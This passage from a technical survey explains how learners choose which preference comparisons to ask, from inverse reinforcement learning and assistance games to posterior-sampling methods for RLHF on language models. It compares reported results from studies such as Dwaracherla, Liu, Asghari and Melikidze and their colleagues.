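Inverse reinforcement learning needs no questions if people already do the task. One demonstration can also provide more information than one comparison. In the running example, watching the user choose freely among all three styles (by the softmax rule with $\eta=1$) provides 0.36 bits, while the best comparison provides 0.30. An hour-long recording of someone driving contains thousands of choices.

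The drawback of demonstrations is that people must be able to do the task reasonably well. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, observe that good demonstrations are often hard to get in robotics, while learning a continuous reward function from choices between two options is very inefficient. They combine the two methods. This is straightforward in Bayesian terms, since the posterior from the demonstrations can serve as the prior for the questions. Posterior sampling then starts with a narrower range of hypotheses, and its questions address what the demonstrations left uncertain.

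Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested how much a full posterior helps when a learner has only demonstrations. They used two kinds of simulated task. In the first, each of four actions led at random to one of roughly a quarter of all the states. The second was a maze in which a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. For each setting they generated 100 random environments, and in each a simulated person with a softmax policy gave one demonstration. Every method received the same demonstration. A method's score was the value its final policy lost under the person's true rewards, summed over all starting states.

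They compared their two samplers with three earlier methods:

- *Linear programming* looks for rewards that make the person's apparent choice in each state beat the next best by as much as possible. It assumes that the person acts optimally.
- *Policy walk* is an earlier Bayesian method with a simpler link between rewards and behaviour.
- *MWAL*, the game-theoretic method, looks for a policy that does well compared with the demonstrator under the least favourable rewards.

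The plain Metropolis–Hastings sampler consistently produced better policies than the person who gave the demonstrations, even when that person was nearly optimal. The hybrid Gibbs sampler did so only sometimes. None of the three older methods improved on the demonstrator on average. MWAL stayed close to the demonstrator's level without exceeding it, perhaps because it guards against the worst case. The other two were often much worse. Longer demonstrations helped the new samplers considerably and the older methods less. The number of states did not affect the ranking.

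The test favoured the new samplers in one respect, because the simulated people made mistakes in exactly the way the samplers' model assumes. Reviewers worried that counting all starting states equally might bias the score. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis checked and reported that the plain sampler's policies were strictly better, so weighting the states differently wouldn't have changed the result. The experiment is good evidence for modelling a demonstrator's mistakes, but it isn't evidence about which questions to ask, because none of the methods involved asking questions.

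### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the learner act in the same environment and both try to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows. The assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues is a small example. In an assistance game, the person may act differently in order to teach the learner, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if nobody were watching.

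Suppose the user prefers reports with tables, but writing one takes an hour and a summary takes ten minutes. Working alone, a busy user writes the summary. If the assistant will write the next hundred reports by copying what it sees, the user has good reason to spend the hour. An assistant that understands that the user may be choosing in order to teach it can draw a stronger conclusion from either choice. It can also decide whether to ask, watch or act, because all three are available actions in the same game.

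This is the most complete formulation of the problem, and posterior sampling is a crude approximation to it. A solution would handle burdensome questions, silence and volunteered information without separate rules for each. But finding one requires planning over everything the user and the assistant might do and learn, which is feasible only for small problems. It also depends on a model of how people reason about the assistant. An assistant that expects the user to be teaching it would misinterpret a user who was just in a hurry. Posterior sampling with comparisons demands less of the person and works with a simpler model of their behavior.

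### Dueling Posterior Sampling against its rivals

The second experiment did involve questions. Novoseller and colleagues ran Dueling Posterior Sampling on three simulated problems:

- *RiverSwim* has six states in a row and two actions. One action leads quickly to a small reward. Repeating the other eventually reaches a much larger one.
- The *random decision problems* have 10 states and 5 actions, with few likely transitions and few large rewards.
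- In *Mountain Car*, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps.

A program compared the total rewards of two trajectories and reported a preference, with four levels of logistic noise and one noisier linear setting. The learner never received the rewards. Two other algorithms served as reference points. *Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo* (EPMC) also learns from preferences, but it explores by taking random actions with some probability. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL) receives the true numerical reward at every step, so its performance shows roughly how well a preference-based learner could do at best.

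Dueling Posterior Sampling did significantly better than EPMC and was competitive with PSRL over 100 runs of each algorithm. In RiverSwim, it usually did best with the second-lowest level of noise. When the answers are almost perfectly reliable, early comparisons keep favouring the small, easy reward, and the learner takes longer to move on from it. Occasional wrong answers help by keeping the learner from ruling out the alternative.

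It is encouraging that a learner with one answer per pair of episodes can come near one that observes every reward. The win over EPMC is less informative, because the experiment scored algorithms on the reward they collected while learning, and random actions directly lower that score. EPMC was designed for comparisons of trajectories that start in the same state, and its designers hadn't presented it as a method for collecting reward online. The experiment shows that choosing questions with two posterior draws works much better than random exploration when mistakes made during learning count. It doesn't show whether this is the best way to choose a question, because it didn't test infomax, expected value of information or an optimistic learner.

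| Method | How it gets its evidence | Where it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Compares the best options under two posterior draws | Many options, long runs, mistakes that count during learning | Ignores the difficulty and cost of questions; rarely the best for a single question |
| Passive collection | Random pairs, or whatever pairs turn up | Cheap answers and evenly spread features | Rarely asks about rare features or the best options |
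| Infomax and information gain | Asks where the candidate reward functions disagree most | An accurate reward model from few questions | May ask about options that nobody would choose |
| Optimal design | Fixes the share of each question in advance | Large batches with known features | Doesn't react to answers |
| Near-tie rule (Zhao and Jun) | Asks where the order of a pair is still in doubt | Ordering every pair correctly | Spends effort on differences that hardly matter and are hard to judge |
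| Expected value of information | Asks what would most improve the next recommendation | A few questions before one decision | Sees no value in questions that matter only in combination |
| Exploration bonus | Favours rare or poorly covered options | Models too large for a posterior | Some versions don't encourage exploration at all |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Watches the person act | Plentiful demonstrations by capable people | Can't ask about what it hasn't seen |
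| Assistance game | Plans asking, watching and acting together | Small problems with a cooperative person | Planning is very hard, and so is modelling how the person teaches |

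## Does it work for language models?

It mostly works in simulation. Since 2024, several groups have used a posterior over reward functions to choose which responses a rater compares, and most of their methods needed far fewer comparisons than picking pairs at random. The groups disagree about which rule should pick the pair. The best rule seems to depend on whether the language model changes during questioning and on what the developer does with the answers.

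### From report styles to responses

Liu and colleagues apply the bandit terms to language models. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an option, and the rater's choice between two responses is the feedback. The language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The process is a form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a model with rewards inferred from people's judgements.

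Posterior sampling is harder with language models than with three report styles, for two reasons. First, a learner rarely sees the same prompt twice, so it can't count wins and losses for each response as Self-Sparring does for each option. It has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others using a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Second, there are too many possible responses to list, let alone score.

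### An ensemble in place of the posterior

An ordinary reward model gives a single estimate of each reward, without its uncertainty. Computing an exact posterior over the model's weights is infeasible. An *epistemic neural network* instead takes an extra input, the *epistemic index* $z$, so that the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes $r(x,y\mid z)$. Each value of $z$ gives a different reward function, and these functions fit the answers so far about equally well. Drawing $z$ at random therefore approximates drawing a reward function from the posterior.

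The simplest version is an ensemble of ten or more small networks ("heads") on top of a language model. Each head takes as input the model's last-layer embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the text. The index specifies which head to use. One draw means picking a head at random and using it to score every candidate response to the prompt.

All the heads learn from the same comparisons, so something has to keep them different. Each head $k$ starts from its own random weights $\phi_k^0$, and training minimises a loss of the form

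$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[\mathcal L(\phi_k\mid D)+\lambda\,\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^0\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures how badly a head predicts the answers $D$ under the Bradley–Terry model. The second term pulls each head back towards its starting point. Where there are plenty of answers, the first term wins and the heads agree. Elsewhere they keep much of their initial disagreement, which plays the part of the prior.

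Ten heads give a crude posterior, in which a response's probability of being best can't lie between 0 and 0.1. If all ten heads favour the same response, redrawing will never produce a different one, so double Thompson sampling has to choose the second response at random. Still, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about ten heads.

They also checked that the disagreement between heads was informative. Suppose half the heads give response A a 90% chance of beating B, and the other half give it 10%. The ensemble's average prediction is 50%, which a single network might also give. But if the same question is asked twice, the single network gives A a 0.25 probability of winning both times. The ensemble gives 0.41, because whichever half of the heads is right, the two answers will probably match. In the test, the ensemble was much better than a single network at predicting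 several answers jointly, but no better at predicting one answer at a time. Only joint prediction shows that a learner can tell a close contest from one it knows little about.

### Why the model has to write the candidates first

Once the learner has drawn a reward function, it needs to find the best response under that function. With three report styles it only has to compare three numbers, but with text it would have to search every possible sequence of words. So all the systems below have one or more language models write a limited number of candidate responses, and then choose a pair from them.

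So the learner can't ask about a response that no model has written. If a model produces some excellent kind of answer once in a hundred attempts, a list of 16 candidates has a 15% chance of containing one, and a list of 100 has a 63% chance. The candidates limit what the learner can find, however good its rule for choosing questions is, and this matters a lot for the choice of rule.

### 2024: a language model that stays fixed

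Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the first of the three main studies with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, which they never retrained. For each prompt, it wrote 100 candidate responses, and the learner picked two. A simulator took the place of a human rater. It scored both responses with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on people's preferences, then chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The answers were noisy enough that two answers to the same question matched 62% of the time on average, as one would expect if raters split about three to one.

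They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- *Passive* querying takes two responses at random from the language model.
- *Boltzmann* exploration uses a single reward estimate and favours responses with high predicted reward.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads.
- Double Thompson sampling takes the best response under each of two draws.

To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues let the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new responses and counted how often the simulator preferred this to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed roughly 3,000 questions to reach the level that passive querying reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, and they suspect that it kept refining its estimates for responses already known to be poor.

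Boltzmann exploration was the best method tested that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but one prompt shows how those estimates can help. The simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, and both learners at some point predicted the opposite. Under double Thompson sampling, the heads still disagreed enough to keep the first response under consideration, and after 40,000 questions the prediction was right. The Boltzmann learner had no measure of how uncertain its estimate was, and it never corrected its prediction.

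### 2024: a language model that learns as well

Later that year, Liu and colleagues retrained the language model as the answers came in. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For each prompt, the latest version of the model generated 20 candidate summaries, and an ensemble of 20 heads scored them. The rater was again simulated, this time by an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always chose the response it scored higher. Most of the training used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

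The first response in each pair was always the best one under a single posterior draw. The rule for choosing the second depended on the kind of regret. In live use, the learner chose it as in double Thompson sampling. For paid labelling, it chose the response whose predicted result against the first had the largest variance across the heads.

With the labelling rule, the method needed only a fifth to a half as many questions as passive online DPO, and it finished with a higher win rate at all three model sizes. Two rival methods for choosing questions or encouraging exploration did less well. One of them, *active preference learning* (APL), clearly beat passive querying at 1 billion parameters but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater, the results were more erratic, but the new method still learned fastest.

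The most useful experiment for this question is a smaller one on the 1-billion-parameter model, in which Liu and colleagues compared their two rules with a version of infomax. They scored each rule on the responses shown during learning and again on the trained model's responses to new prompts.

| Rule | Responses shown during learning | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Slowest to improve |
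| One draw, then greatest variance | In between | Best |
| Greatest variance for the whole pair (infomax) | Worst | In between |

On the second measure, then, infomax beat double Thompson sampling, the reverse of what Dwaracherla and colleagues had found a few months earlier.

### 2026: ten times fewer comparisons

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest of these gains. It comes from a Google DeepMind group that includes three of the four researchers behind the first study. The group trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current model generated 16 candidate responses, and an ensemble of 100 heads picked the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater's choices, again with Bradley–Terry noise.

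One of their examples shows which kind of pair the rule selects. The prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The two responses with the least variance were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and comparing them would teach the learner nothing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

The system made heavy use of each answer. The answers updated the reward model, which then supplied the training signal for the language model. For each prompt that went to the rater, the language model trained on the pair in the question and also on the candidates with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It then trained on further prompts that the rater never saw. For a response $Y$ set against $Y'$, the signal was

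$$P(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

The small positive constant $\epsilon$ solved a practical problem. Without it, online training improved the model for a while and then ruined it.

Asghari and colleagues compared this system with *offline* RLHF, in which the original model writes all the responses and training starts only after people have made all their choices. The new system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000.

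They also project a gain of 1,000 times, so that a million choices would match a billion collected offline. Nobody has measured this. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve at least 5,000 times beyond the data. It also assumes that the share of comparisons the model fails to win falls as a power of the number of choices. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the exponent for the new system has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were only 1.5 times, the gain at a million choices would be about 70. The thousandfold gain therefore depends on a small difference in the shapes of the two curves. The evidence for the tenfold gain is solid, but it comes from a simulated rater.

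#### How much comes from choosing the question?

Posterior-based questions account for only part of the tenfold gain, because the new system also updates the model continuously. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that updates continuously but asks about two of the 16 candidates at random. In their plot of win rates, this version does much better than offline training, and choosing the question adds another large improvement. They conclude that each change matters a great deal, but they give a figure only for the two together.

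The earlier tenfold reduction from Dwaracherla and colleagues is cleaner in this respect, because the language model stayed fixed and only the reward model's learning differed. But its baseline was passive querying of a small model, so the two figures aren't comparable.

### Why did infomax come back?

The method that Asghari and colleagues call "information-directed" is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. Unlike information-directed sampling in the earlier sense, it ignores regret.

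The most likely explanation is that the candidate responses changed. A fixed language model keeps writing responses like the poor report styles E and F from the previous section, and infomax wastes questions on them. A model that keeps improving writes fewer and fewer of these, so they disappear from the candidates before infomax can select them. The improving model therefore keeps the questions focused on responses that might be best, as the second posterior draw did in double Thompson sampling, and infomax can select the most informative questions about those responses.

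Liu and colleagues' small experiment fits this account, since their language model was improving too, and it learned faster with infomax than with double Thompson sampling. They also attribute the difference to double Thompson sampling's tendency to pair two responses of similar high quality, because such pairs produce smaller updates under DPO. This second reason can't explain the 2026 result by itself, because that system didn't rely on the rater's pairs alone to train the language model.

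Differences in the numbers of candidates and heads may also have helped. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs, and with 16 there are only 120. If predictions are roughly normal, a variance estimated from ten heads is typically off by almost half, and one estimated from 100 heads by about 14%. A rule that picks the largest of 4,950 poor estimates will often choose a pair whose variance has been overestimated. This may have affected infomax much more in 2024 than in 2026.

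None of this is settled, because Asghari and colleagues didn't run their system with double Thompson sampling. Their result shows that infomax works very well with an improving model, but not that it works better than double Thompson sampling. For live use, Liu and colleagues found infomax the worst of the three rules.

### A cheaper posterior

In November 2025, Cercola and colleagues tested an alternative to ensembles, the last-layer Laplace approximation described earlier, on Pythia-70M, a very small model. This method needs one trained network and a matrix for the roughly 512 weights in the final layer. The learner draws from the posterior and picks the best response under that draw as the first of the pair. It picks the second using a weight $\alpha$, which ranges from choosing purely by variance ($\alpha=0$) to favoring strong candidates ($\alpha=1$).

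PairRM, an existing reward model, stood in for the rater. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward model predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences with the best setting and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs (guessing would score 50%). After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. Using 1,000 test questions gives each figure an error of about 1.5 points, too little to explain the second gap. But the random-pair baseline did worse with 2.5 times as much data, which suggests that training varied a lot from run to run. The study shows that the low-compute posterior is usable, but not much more. It didn't test whether the resulting language model was any better.

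### When the answers are also the training data

In Asghari and colleagues' system, the rater's answers train a reward model, which can then pick other pairs for the language model to learn from. Many developers instead use DPO to train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Each pair then has to both inform the learner and be a good training example for the language model, and these aims can conflict.

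*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote one candidate response, an ensemble estimated their rewards, and a large language model judged the chosen pair. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting data with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

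| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model, mean of four benchmarks | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double *reversed* Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Both bandit rules did worse than random pairs for the language model. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as designed, but the model learned little from comparing two excellent responses. The reversed version pairs the best response under one posterior draw with the worst under another. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 chosen at random or by the standard bandit rules.

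The result depends partly on DPO. With two other training methods, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did very well, though only with large data sets. The reversed rule also needs a list that contains bad responses. Thirty models of very different sizes produce many of these, but a single good model may not. The rule would also be a very poor choice for live use, because half of the responses it shows people are meant to be bad.

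At first sight, this conflicts with Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, who advise developers to compare responses with *moderate* differences in reward. Their argument concerns how much an answer reveals about the reward model's last layer. In the simplest case there is one unknown weight $\theta$, and the two responses differ by $x$ in the feature it multiplies. The answer then provides an amount of (Fisher) information equal to

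$$x^2\,p\,(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

This is zero for identical responses and almost zero when one response is almost certain to win. If $\theta=1$, it peaks at a reward difference of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. That difference is "moderate" compared with the gap between the best and worst of 30 models, but much larger than one would expect between two responses that could each be the best. According to both papers, near-ties make poor questions.

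Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they compared APL with random pairs in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and several simulated judges, and found almost no difference in win rates. APL took about 20 times as long per round. Its one clear benefit was stability. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random pairs sometimes badly damaged the model's general abilities, with an average loss of about 10 points on standard benchmarks, and APL prevented this. They suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well.

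This is a fair warning about active selection in general, but it doesn't test posterior sampling, because APL has no posterior. APL picks the prompts on which the language model's output varies most, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. Liu and colleagues had already found that APL's advantage faded as models grew, while their posterior-based method kept its advantage.

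### Asking only about contested prompts

All the systems here that use a posterior choose a pair for whatever prompt comes up. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), the learner can also skip the question. Each head of the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest among 20 candidates. The entropy of the votes measures the ensemble's uncertainty about which response is best, and is its version of $H(a^*)$ from the regret proofs. If the entropy is high, the rater compares a pair chosen by Liu and colleagues' labelling rule. Otherwise, the ensemble supplies the answer. The language model trains on both kinds of answer, but the ensemble trains only on the rater's, because otherwise it would be learning from its own predictions.

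The learner sets a new cut-off for each batch, where it best separates the scores into a high and a low group. It also drops pairs for which the heads all predict a preference probability close to 50%.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method used 31,500 questions, while Liu and colleagues' method used 45,300 and passive online DPO used 64,000. Its final win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a language model with a correction for length, was 15.3%, compared with 14.2% for Liu and colleagues' method and 12.9% for passive online DPO. On two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, it finished about level with Liu and colleagues' method while using 40% and 33% fewer questions, respectively. In a control experiment on the smaller Llama model, the learner sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. The results were worse at every budget, so it matters *which* prompts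 the learner skips.

This resembles the rule in Interactive Thompson Sampling, where the learner asks only if two posterior draws disagree. It has the same weakness, because the cut-off doesn't depend on how burdensome a question is.

### Who answered the questions?

In every experiment so far in this section, software answered the learner's questions.

| Study | Language model | Stand-in for the posterior | Simulated rater |
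|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, fixed | 10 heads | Reward model, with noise |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | 20 heads | Reward model, no noise; GPT-4o-mini in one test |
| Cercola and colleagues | Pythia, 70M | Laplace, last layer | Reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9B | 100 heads | Reward model, with noise |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3, 8B | Ensemble | Language model that scores each response |
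| Oh and colleagues | Four models, up to 7B | None | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Singhal and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B; Llama 1B and 8B | Ensemble | Reward model, no noise |

Simulated raters let researchers repeat an experiment many times, and several were trained on real people's preferences. But they are easier to learn from than people are. The noisy ones answer by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the learner's model of the rater is correct by construction. The noiseless ones never contradict themselves. None of the simulated raters gets tired, and their earlier answers don't affect their later ones. The rater used by Dwaracherla and colleagues agreed with people's recorded preferences about 75% of the time, so a learner that matched its preferences perfectly would still have learned preferences somewhat different from people's.

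Two studies come closer to asking people by using comparisons that human raters had already made, in a public data set from Anthropic. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selects pairs from a pool of 160,800 using a method from optimal design. Models trained on the selected pairs did better than models trained on pairs chosen by a benchmark rule, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Zhao and Jun trained a reward model on actively chosen pairs from the same data set and used it to pick the best of eight responses. Two larger reward models scored its picks higher than those of reward models trained with other selection rules, though the advantage over D-optimal design was slight. In both studies, the learner can choose only questions that raters have already answered, and neither study uses posterior sampling.

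The evidence from people answering live questions drawn from a posterior comes from robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) had participants compare ways for a robot to carry a mug of coffee. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks, and the learner drew new samples from its posterior after every answer. The experimenters had told participants what the robot should do, such as keep the mug upright and away from a laptop. So even this study tests how well people can answer for a given set of goals, not whether the learner can find out what people themselves want.
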